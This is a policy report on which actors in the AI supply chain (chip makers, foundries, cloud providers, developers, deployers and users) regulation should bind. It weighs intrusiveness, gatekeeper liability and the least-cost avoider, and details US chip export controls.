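# Which actors to regulate in AI governance: chip makers, cloud providers, developers, deployers and users

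## The actors between an AI chip and its effects

AI regulation is the law and public policy that governments use to try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence. Every rule places a legal duty on a person or organisation, called the *regulated party*. For example, a chip maker may have to seek permission before exporting chips, or an employer may have to tell applicants that software ranked them. A rule can also affect people who have no duty under it, such as the customers of a company that withdraws a product rather than comply.

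Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A bill on deepfakes and a bill on hiring software concern different companies at different points in the chain of production, though the press calls all these bills "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein divide the chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications, the platforms through which AI output reaches the world, and end users. Stages nearer to the making of chips and models are called *upstream*, and those nearer to their use are called *downstream*.

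One of their examples of a harm with no obvious culprit is somebody relying on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. Suppose a health company offers its patients a chatbot, and the chatbot states the wrong dose for a drug.

### From the factory to the data centre

The chatbot runs on advanced chips, which the leading factories cannot make without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, which print very fine circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design the chips. ASML knows which factories have its machines and can refuse to supply a factory, TSMC knows whose designs it manufactures, and Nvidia knows who buys from it, but none of them can see the chatbot running on the chips. The same chip can be used for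 climate modelling and weapons work, so a refusal to sell stops good and bad uses alike, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein count controls at this stage among the bluntest available.

A *chokepoint* is a stage that an activity must pass through and that few actors control. The case for treating chips as a chokepoint rests on market shares, and some of the figures people cite are old. Curl and Rozenshtein write that Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML makes all EUV machines. They cite 2021 work by Khan, Peterson and Mann for the concentration of the supply chain.

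The range is now too high for Nvidia on at least one measure. The company supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). A JPMorgan report, summarised in *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, gives Nvidia 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but only 39% of the computing power that leading AI developers have contracted to buy. Nvidia looks bigger when measured by revenue than by computing power because it sells to outsiders at a profit, while Google until recently made its chips for itself, and the research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database values those chips at roughly what Google pays its suppliers. The 39% covers future purchases by a handful of customers, so it suggests a decline but doesn't show that one has already happened across the market.

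Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

How much this matters to a regulator depends on which company gains. When Google or AMD takes business from Nvidia, the regulator has one or two more chip designers to watch, but TSMC still makes most of the chips. Huawei's growth is more serious because US rules keep it out of TSMC's factories and its chips come from a separate supply chain. TSMC's position is dominant, but the 90% figure is best read as a rough and ageing estimate.

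Finished chips go into data centres, where they supply *compute*, the computing power that trains or runs AI models. Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI compares owners by converting every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and ranks Google first. A Network World report on the same data, reposted by longform.social, gives Microsoft just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and most of Epoch AI's error ranges for chip sales span a factor of about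 two, so the order of the smaller owners is less certain than the dominance of the five.

A company that rents computing power to others is a *compute provider*, or cloud provider. Some very large owners of compute, such as Meta, use their chips mainly for their own products instead of renting them out. Most developers who rent compute use Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These companies know who their customers are, and because they charge by use, they already measure how much computing each customer consumes. They can also cut a customer off immediately, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. But providers can infer little about what a customer is making from the chip-hours they bill.

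### Training and running a model

A developer makes a model by *training* it. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes a vast body of text or images and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The developer or a customer then *runs* the model, which means giving it a question and having it compute an answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development and notes that many copies of the finished model can run afterwards.

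Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two are. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens then needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 chips would need about 17 days. Running the model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about half a second on one chip. A copy of the model fits in the memory of a few chips.

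Running the model takes little compute per answer, but at a billion such answers a day, all the copies together use as much compute in a month as the training run did. The copies can run in different places, because the chips that answer one patient don't need to exchange data with the chips that answer another. In training, by contrast, the chips must keep combining their results, so developers usually put them together in one cluster to limit communication overhead.

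Large training runs are therefore hard to hide. They need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, usually at one site. Amazon's campus in Indiana, for example, had roughly 500,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips running for the AI developer Anthropic by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The health company's chatbot, by contrast, may run on a few chips among thousands in a building that also serves banks and games studios. A regulator would therefore have a small number of sites to examine for training, but many more for use.

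It is hard to tell from chip sales which of the two kinds of work a buyer has in mind. Nvidia dominates the market for both (Koh, 2026, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*), and many of its chips can do either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rule that covers all large chip purchases or rentals will therefore take in many organisations that are not building anything near the most capable models.

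### From the model to the patient

*Frontier developers* are companies that train models among the most capable of their time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and a market profile that Curl and Rozenshtein cite puts the number of frontier labs at roughly twelve. The thresholds for defining this group are discussed later. Data suppliers provide training data to these developers. They include web scrapers and firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare expert data. A supplier can remove private or faulty records before they spread into a model. The developer decides what the model learns from the data, tests it for known failures, and can delay its release. In the chatbot example, the developer could have trained the model to be more careful about doses, but it could not have known that this health company would put the model in front of these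 patients.

The health company is a *deployer*, an organisation that puts a model to work in a product, service or decision. Deployers include makers of hiring software and courts that use risk scores, and anyone who can pay for access to a model can become one. A deployer can see where the model is used and what people complain about. It can add warnings, block questions about doses, or take the product down, but it often cannot repair the model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that the firms nearest the customer, some of them small businesses, may lack the access or ability to deal with every risk, and need a way to report faults to the supplier who can fix them. The supply chain can also branch. Brown describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, whose maker bought the voice recognition part from another company.

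The last actor is the *end user*, the person or organisation that uses the product. There are hundreds of millions of end users. The patient knows what she asked and why, and could check the answer with a pharmacist. One more business, the online pharmacy that sells her the drug, may stand between her and the physical harm. Curl and Rozenshtein treat such platforms as the last major chokepoint before a harm occurs. A marketplace can refuse a sale, but large ones handle billions of transactions and usually cannot tell whether AI played any part in a purchase.

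Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture. Suppliers deliberately keep some information confidential, and other gaps are unavoidable because a fault may arise only when one company's model interacts with another company's software. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the regulated business that uses the AI as the main responsible party and add duties for the suppliers who shaped the risk. A bank or a hospital might reasonably object to bearing the main responsibility when it knows the least about how the model works.

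### One company, several roles

The stages are activities, and one company can carry out several of them. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, holds a large store of video through YouTube, trains the Gemini models and offers them to the public in its own app. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google's compute is split among Google DeepMind, other internal work and outside cloud customers. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate companies by the role they play in the path to a harm. Under this approach, a company with several roles would have the duties that come with each.

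Many proposals for regulating compute providers assume that the provider monitors a separate customer who trains the model. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, it is both provider and customer, so a duty to check on customers does nothing. When Anthropic trains on chips rented from Google or Amazon, which supply most of its compute according to Epoch AI, the provider and customer are separate companies, but they compete. If a rule required Google to inspect Anthropic's training, Google would see a rival's methods.

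Statutory terms add some confusion. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider", a word that elsewhere often means the cloud company. Reed and colleagues point out that the Act's "deployer" is the business they call the user.

### Whom existing rules bind

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* provides the broadest count of who owes duties under AI rules. It classifies more than 1,000 laws, standards and policy documents as they stood on 23 March 2026. A language model recorded each document's "targets", meaning those who must comply. Developers and deployers received nearly identical attention. The Initiative takes this as a sign that governments, which proposed most of the documents, consider the two comparably responsible.

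That reading goes somewhat further than the data support. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that most of the documents are American, federal and in English, and that the model tended to record coverage wherever a text used governance language. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that keeps the archive, reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers before the full run, but on only six documents. A fuller validation is still under way.

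The archive also mixes rules in force with rules that never took effect or have lapsed. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, by learnbydoingwithsteven, uses figures from the April 2026 update to report that 44% of the documents classed as binding law are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. Counting documents also gives a short guideline the same weight as the export controls on chips.

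In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used 684 of the federal documents and found that health care and finance get less AI-specific attention than experts' ratings of their vulnerability would suggest. They add that the archive typically leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. For the chatbot, this is the most important gap. Negligence law, consumer protection law and medical device rules existed before the chatbot, and they fall mostly on the people who sell and use products. Deployers and users therefore probably have more legal duties than the map shows, and their near-equality with developers holds only for rules written with AI in mind.

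The health company may already owe its patients a good deal. The question is whether a rule should also bind other actors, including those further up the chain, and how each choice would affect the rest. A duty on chip makers would involve very few companies, which may make it easier to enforce and less of a burden on everyone else, but it would do nothing about a wrong dose. The developer could make the model more cautious, but then every doctor who wants a plain answer would get a vaguer one. If the user had been a poisoner looking for a lethal dose, the health company's warnings would have been useless, and the case for acting against the user or the pharmacy would have been much stronger.

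## How the number and kind of regulated parties determine intrusiveness

The usual argument for regulating a few chip makers or developers is that it would leave everyone else alone. Sometimes it would. But a government can bind ten companies and still reach into the lives of a billion people, if the duty on each company is to check its customers. *Intrusiveness* means how far a regime reaches into lawful activity, and it has four measures:

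- parties bound: how many people or organisations have a duty under the rule;
- depth of access: what each of them must do or reveal, from filing a yearly form to giving inspectors a desk and a view of unpublished research;
- bystanders checked: how many people with no duty of their own must pass a check, such as showing identification before they can use a chatbot;
- lawful use blocked: what people can no longer do, such as the doctor who cannot get a plain answer about a dose.

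There can be far more bystanders than regulated parties, because a few suppliers serve many others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents the industry as a network, with an arrow from each supplier to every organisation it supplies. A company's "descendants" are all the organisations you can reach by following the arrows from it, down to the end users. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers found about 9,700 organisations in some 13,000 public documents. The true number must be larger, since the documents leave out private deals and coverage is best around the big developers.

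### A formula and three invented regimes

The first three measures fit into a simple formula for the yearly burden of a regime:

burden = N(c + v) + M·r

N is the number of regulated parties, c is what each spends to comply, and v is the cost of inspecting each one. M is the number of bystanders checked, and r is the burden on each bystander in money, time and lost privacy. The fourth measure, blocked use, has no term because it is the value of things people would otherwise have done, and hardly anyone records those. A regulator has to estimate it separately.

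All the figures in this table are invented. They compare three regimes over one year.

| Regime | N | c + v | M | r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors live on site at frontier developers | 10 | $50m + $20m | 0 | none | $700m |
| Deployers file yearly reports | 100,000 | $5,000 + $500 | 0 | none | $550m |
| Chatbot companies screen all their users | 10 | $20m + $1m | 1 billion | $2 | $2,210m |

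Regulating deployers costs less in total than inspecting developers on site, even though there are 10,000 times as many deployers. Inspection would be the less expensive regime only if it cost under $55 million per developer.

The screening regime binds ten companies, the same number as the inspection regime. If we count only what those companies and their inspectors spend, screening costs $210 million and is the lightest of the three regimes. If we include the users, it is the heaviest by a factor of three. The ranking depends on r, and screening would be the lightest again if it cost each user less than 34 cents a year. At $20 an hour, 34 cents is about a minute of a user's time. People will disagree about whether letting a company keep a copy of her passport is a greater burden than that.

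A single total also doesn't show how the cost is distributed. A bill of $70 million is 0.7% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, while $5,500 is more than 1% for a small business that earns $500,000. Cost is also a poor measure of how deeply regulation intrudes. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that giving more people access to sensitive commercial data makes a leak more likely. A developer might worry much more about an inspector taking a job with a rival than about the inspectors' salaries.

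### Enforcing the law through gatekeepers

The screening regime uses companies to police other people. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave this strategy its standard analysis. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the analysis to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using it, which in plainer words are:

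1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. The law can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which correspond to M·r and the lawful use blocked.

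The wrong dose from the health company's chatbot fails the first condition because the company is a known business that a court can reach, so regulators don't need a cloud provider to police it. The case for gatekeepers is stronger when an anonymous user abroad wants help with a weapon, because no court is likely to find him. But this case may not meet the third condition, because he may be able to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Alexander that very capable open-weight models make compute chokepoints partly obsolete, because the people who run them don't depend on a small number of cloud companies.

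The cost of meeting the fourth condition depends on the kind of gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A cloud company that compares new customers with a sanctions list is a bouncer, and most customers will hardly notice the check. A chatbot company that must judge whether conversations are leading to a crime is much closer to a chaperone. An accountant can chaperone a few dozen clients because she knows their businesses, but a chatbot company would have to do it for millions of people it doesn't know.

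Liability can also discourage gatekeepers from monitoring their customers. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases about early online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, with little responsibility for what its subscribers posted, because the court believed (wrongly) that CompuServe could not screen posts in advance. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy like a publisher, with much more responsibility, because Prodigy did screen posts. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. Congress overrode that decision the following year, but the incentive is general. A cloud provider that is liable only for what it knows about its customers has a reason to learn less about them.

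Strict liability, which applies regardless of what the gatekeeper knew, has the opposite fault of driving gatekeepers to reject too many customers. A company that earns $20 a month from a customer but could owe millions for that customer's crimes will turn away anyone who looks suspicious. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) treats the scope of such liability as a trade-off between the incentive to prevent misconduct and the damage to the markets in which gatekeepers work.

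A milder version requires only reports. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would tell the regulator about clients they suspect, but would not have to do more to stop them. This blocks less lawful use than a duty to refuse service, but it probably sends more innocent people's names to the authorities, because a needless report has very little downside for the gatekeeper.

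Counting only the regulated firms would miss the authority that regulation can give those firms over others. Public inspectors usually answer to a legislature and the courts, but a company that closes an account may answer only to its own terms of service. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as public enforcers, describes rules under which firms must reserve the right to inspect third parties and then pressure or punish those who break the rules. It presents this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that bad design would create a large area of unaccountable authority.

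### Finding the least-cost avoider

Kraakman's conditions help a government decide whether to recruit a gatekeeper, while an older idea from accident law, the *least-cost avoider*, helps it decide which of several parties should pay for a harm. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* credits Guido Calabresi's book on accident law with giving the field its vocabulary, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) states that, for accidents and pollution, economic efficiency suggests putting the costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

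Which party can prevent a fault most cheaply depends on the side effects of the fix and on how many parties must make it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the developer could prevent nearly all wrong doses by spending $500,000 on more cautious training, while the health company could do so by spending $1 million on checking every dose against a drug database. On those figures alone, the developer is cheaper. But if the more cautious model gave doctors vaguer answers, and these did $15 million of damage a year, the developer's true cost would be $15.5 million and the health company would be the better choice. If a hundred health companies used the same model and each had to build its own database check, they would spend $100 million between them, and the developer would be cheaper again.

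Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. As starting points, they suggest developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, such as false statements by a model, and the end user for deliberate misuse. For material harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest it may be right to make everyone in the production chain liable for the whole harm.

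When nobody knows which party can avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act, by paying or bargaining with it. In AI, that is probably the developer, which writes the terms on which thousands of deployers use its model. A small clinic cannot renegotiate those terms. But a developer can also use this bargaining power to shift the responsibility to others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, who lack practical control. Placing the cost on the developer therefore works only if the law limits what it can pass on by contract.

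The principle also assumes that one party's precaution is enough, as when two barges are on a collision course and only one has to turn. In AI, one precaution often isn't enough, because a developer's tests and a deployer's warnings catch different mistakes. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the full burden on any one party in the chain makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Calabresi and Melamed also consider the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice, not just cost. A patient who could have avoided an overdose by phoning a pharmacist for free may be the cheapest avoider, but few people would want her to bear the cost of it.

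### Why upstream rules are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein decide where a rule belongs by asking whether people can recognise the harm without context. A sexual image of a child is recognisably harmful whoever made it and for whatever reason. Upstream rules suit harms like this, because chip makers and cloud providers can restrict a capability without judging each use of it. A false video of a politician may be disinformation or satire, and telling which requires knowing how people distributed and received it. Rules for such harms fit better downstream, where deployers and users know more about the context.

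Few harms are truly independent of context. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and the skill that produces phishing emails also produces ordinary marketing. An upstream rule against such a capability therefore blocks many lawful uses. A downstream rule can be more precise. For example, a company could forbid its customers to make political advertisements with its tool while allowing their other political speech. But it would have to monitor what they make, and smaller companies may lack the money or motive to do so.

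Moving a rule downstream usually means that it blocks less lawful use but binds more parties or subjects more bystanders to checks. No position in the chain minimises all four measures, except for the rare harm that can be recognised without context.

Some specialised models take relatively little compute to train, so a compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous one would also catch many harmless models. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4. They would therefore keep compute controls for risks that come from a small number of compute-intensive models, and for harms too large for anyone to compensate the victims afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein add cases where the wrongdoers are foreign or anonymous, so a government could not punish them under a downstream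 rule. In these cases, a government may reasonably accept that its controls block some harmless use, provided it has honestly estimated how much.

### The carbon tax as the clean case

A carbon tax is the best example of an upstream rule that binds few parties and burdens hardly anyone else. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) calculated in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* that the United States could tax about 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions at fewer than 3,000 collection points. The country then had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 working oil refineries. Taxing petrol at the refinery avoids the need to measure emissions from each vehicle.

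The figures hold up fairly well. The 80% is the share of US emissions in 2006 that came from burning fossil fuels. Metcalf and Weisbach count 1,438 coal mines, 500 large natural gas operators and 55 places where gas enters or leaves the country. Refineries bring the total to 2,139 collection points, which leaves room under 3,000 for imports of coal and refined oil. The 500 gas operators produced a little over 93% of the country's gas, so the tax would miss perhaps one percentage point of total emissions. Brookings (2014) repeats both figures. A US Treasury paper, published in Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, gives a slightly lower fossil fuel share of roughly 76%. Metcalf and Weisbach also say that a broader tax could reach almost 90%, but that depends on their judgement that about half of the remaining emissions could feasibly be included.

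Regulating upstream does not always mean regulating fewer parties, even in carbon pricing. The United States had 1,470 coal-fired generating units, about as many as it had coal mines, and Metcalf and Weisbach thought that taxing the power plants would be no harder than taxing the mines. They also noted that no carbon pricing scheme at the time collected upstream. The European Union's scheme, for example, applied to power plants and large industrial users, possibly because governments wanted to leave out transport, which already paid high fuel taxes.

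A carbon tax collected from refineries works without anyone checking drivers or forbidding journeys, for two reasons. First, a unit of fuel emits the same carbon whenever and wherever someone burns it, so the government can tax the fuel without tracking its use. Second, the party that sends in the money does not necessarily bear the tax. The refinery raises its price, and the driver pays more and decides whether the journey is still worth it.

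Neither principle carries over well to AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever burns it, but the harm from an hour of computing depends on the customer. A tax on chip-hours would raise the cost of a cancer study and an attack on a hospital's network by the same amount, so it would reduce computing overall without singling out harmful uses.

The carbon tax has an exception for harmless use. Metcalf and Weisbach would give a credit for oil that ends up in asphalt, or leave it untaxed, because its carbon stays out of the air. A refinery can easily tell asphalt from petrol. In AI, the great majority of uses are harmless, so an equivalent exception would cover nearly everything, and customers could claim it only by letting someone see what they were doing. Taxing chips would let the government avoid checking users, but refunding the tax for harmless uses would require checking them.

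The second principle fails because companies can pass a cost down a supply chain much more easily than a duty of care. If a chip maker had to pay for every overdose that involved its chips, it could raise its prices, but the health company would not learn from the higher prices which doses were wrong.

The comparison with a carbon tax works better when the danger lies in the model itself. If a model were likely to do serious harm whoever used it, regulating the few companies able to train it would resemble taxing refineries, and users' intentions would hardly matter. How many AI harms are of this kind is disputed, and the carbon tax's usefulness as a guide for AI regulators depends largely on the answer.

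### When fewer parties means less intrusion

Regulating fewer parties is less intrusive when each can comply by changing its own conduct, when the harm is much the same whoever uses the product, and when users cannot easily get the product elsewhere. Refineries meet all three conditions reasonably well, but AI companies meet them only for some duties.

Two rules that regulate the same number of parties can differ in intrusiveness because of what they require. If a government requires ten developers to protect their models from theft, the developers will spend money on locks, software and guards, and their customers will notice nothing. If it instead requires the same ten developers to verify every user's identity, they will have to check perhaps a billion people, and the checks will wrongly turn some of them away.

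The scope of a duty also affects how intrusive it is. Heim and colleagues suggest that know-your-customer rules, which make a supplier establish who its customers are, should apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing. They expect this to put almost no privacy burden on consumers, and note that providers could use information they already have, such as the type of chip and the hours of use. In an invented example, checking a provider's 500 large customers at $10,000 each would cost those customers $5 million in total, while checking all 5 million of its account holders at $20 each would cost them $100 million, even though the provider is the regulated party in both cases.

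A government that regulates only a few parties may be tempted to demand more of each. In the extreme case, the only regulated party would be a single international body with a monopoly on training the most capable models, and everyone else would lose the right to train them. Heavy obligations on a few firms may also protect those firms from new competitors.

A separate advantage of regulating fewer parties is that the rule is easier to enforce. An agency that can carry out 1,000 inspections a year could visit each of ten developers every few days, but would reach only 1% of 100,000 deployers. Curl and Rozenshtein cite criminological research that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so deployers might well ignore a rule that developers would obey. They also warn that in markets that are easy to enter, rules that bind only established companies may push the activity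 towards less scrupulous ones. The government would then have to regulate the newcomers too, and the number of regulated parties would no longer be small.

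## Controls on chip makers and on the chips themselves

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, so chip makers are one of the few groups in the AI supply chain that a government has several years' experience of regulating. The usual case for starting with them comes from Sastry and colleagues, who list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms:

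- *Detectability*: large-scale AI is hard to hide, because of the chips and electricity it needs.
- *Excludability*: a chip is a physical object, so a supplier can keep it from somebody. Keeping a dataset or a trained model from people is much harder.
- *Quantifiability*: people can measure and report computing power easily, and check the reports.
- *Concentrated supply*: a handful of companies dominate chip design, lithography machines and manufacturing.

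These properties could let a government find out who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues disagree with one another about which of these a government should do.

All four properties are strongest when a chip is sold. Nvidia can count the chips in a shipment and refuse to send it. Once the chips are in a warehouse abroad, excluding anyone from using them depends on the buyer's honesty, and an unplugged chip draws no power that could reveal it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify the user after the sale and detect shipments that pass through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

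### How an export control works

Suppose a supplier wants to send a rack of AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires the supplier to classify the chips first. The category for advanced AI chips is called 3A090, and it depends mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

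An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the strictest part of the category if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, so it exceeds both limits.

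The supplier must then check where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. Shipments to some destinations always need a licence, and a buyer's parent company can make one necessary anywhere. According to Quartz (2026), BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that the licence requirement covers firms headquartered in China and their subsidiaries, wherever they operate. BIS said this clarified a rule in force since 2023. If the Malaysian data centre belonged to a Chinese group, the supplier would therefore need a licence.

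Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which is how a US regulation binds TSMC in Taiwan. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that making chips that exceed the thresholds without American tools is extremely challenging, so BIS expected the rule to reach nearly everyone who could make them.

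Finally, the supplier must investigate anything suspicious about the deal. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", and a supplier who sees one has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers don't settle the matter, the supplier should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 goes further by requiring suppliers to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by people in countries under a US arms embargo.

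When a supplier applies, BIS will almost certainly reject the application if there is a presumption of denial, but it weighs each sale individually under case-by-case review.

### What a foundry must presume

Foundries such as TSMC make chips to other companies' designs, and they can't easily tell what they are making. BIS had told them to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order chips just under the limit and pay another company to package them into something more powerful. For example, two chips with 45 billion transistors each would pass separately but could be combined into a product with 90 billion.

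Foundries also had trouble checking what customers told them. Contracts could forbid a foundry from studying the customer's design file, and BIS acknowledged that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Some customers lied, and BIS wrote that Chinese buyers had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies.

In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the designer calls it. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, so nobody can deceive it on that point. The presumption applies worldwide, and there are three ways to overcome it:

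1. The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the criteria for a temporary "authorised" status, and vouches that the chip is below the performance limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on another BIS list makes the attestation.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in some cases if the product has no high-bandwidth memory. The limit applies to the finished package, so companies can no longer get around it by packaging two chips of 45 billion transistors together.

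In return for their status, authorised designers must give the foundry a form on which they vet their own customers, and the foundry must pass it to BIS, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that these duties supplement the checks foundries already had to make. Foundries therefore screen designers, designers screen their customers, and the government learns about companies two steps away from the foundry it regulates.

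BIS has had to give designers more time. Under the original timetable, designers could rely on authorised status after 13 April 2026 only if they had applied for approval, and then for only 180 days. BIS (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. The rule of November 2026 then narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are located in certain places or have parent companies headquartered there.

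### The rules since October 2022

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send chips above a performance threshold to China. The threshold also took account of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it changed how the threshold was measured, extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries to prevent smuggling through them, and put 13 Chinese chip companies on its list of restricted firms. A rule in December 2024 added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment.

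The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious of these controls. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on a country's tier. Close allies would have had nearly free access and embargoed countries almost none, while most countries would have faced limits on the quantity of chips. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some AI models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its stated aims as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

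Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, and that month, after protests from industry and several allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS left it in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during that time over which provisions were still valid.

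The United States loosened its controls on China in the meantime. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects the change to a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States. The tariff carried out President Trump's offer to allow the sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A tariff doesn't reduce a threat to national security, so the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the reason BIS had given for the controls.

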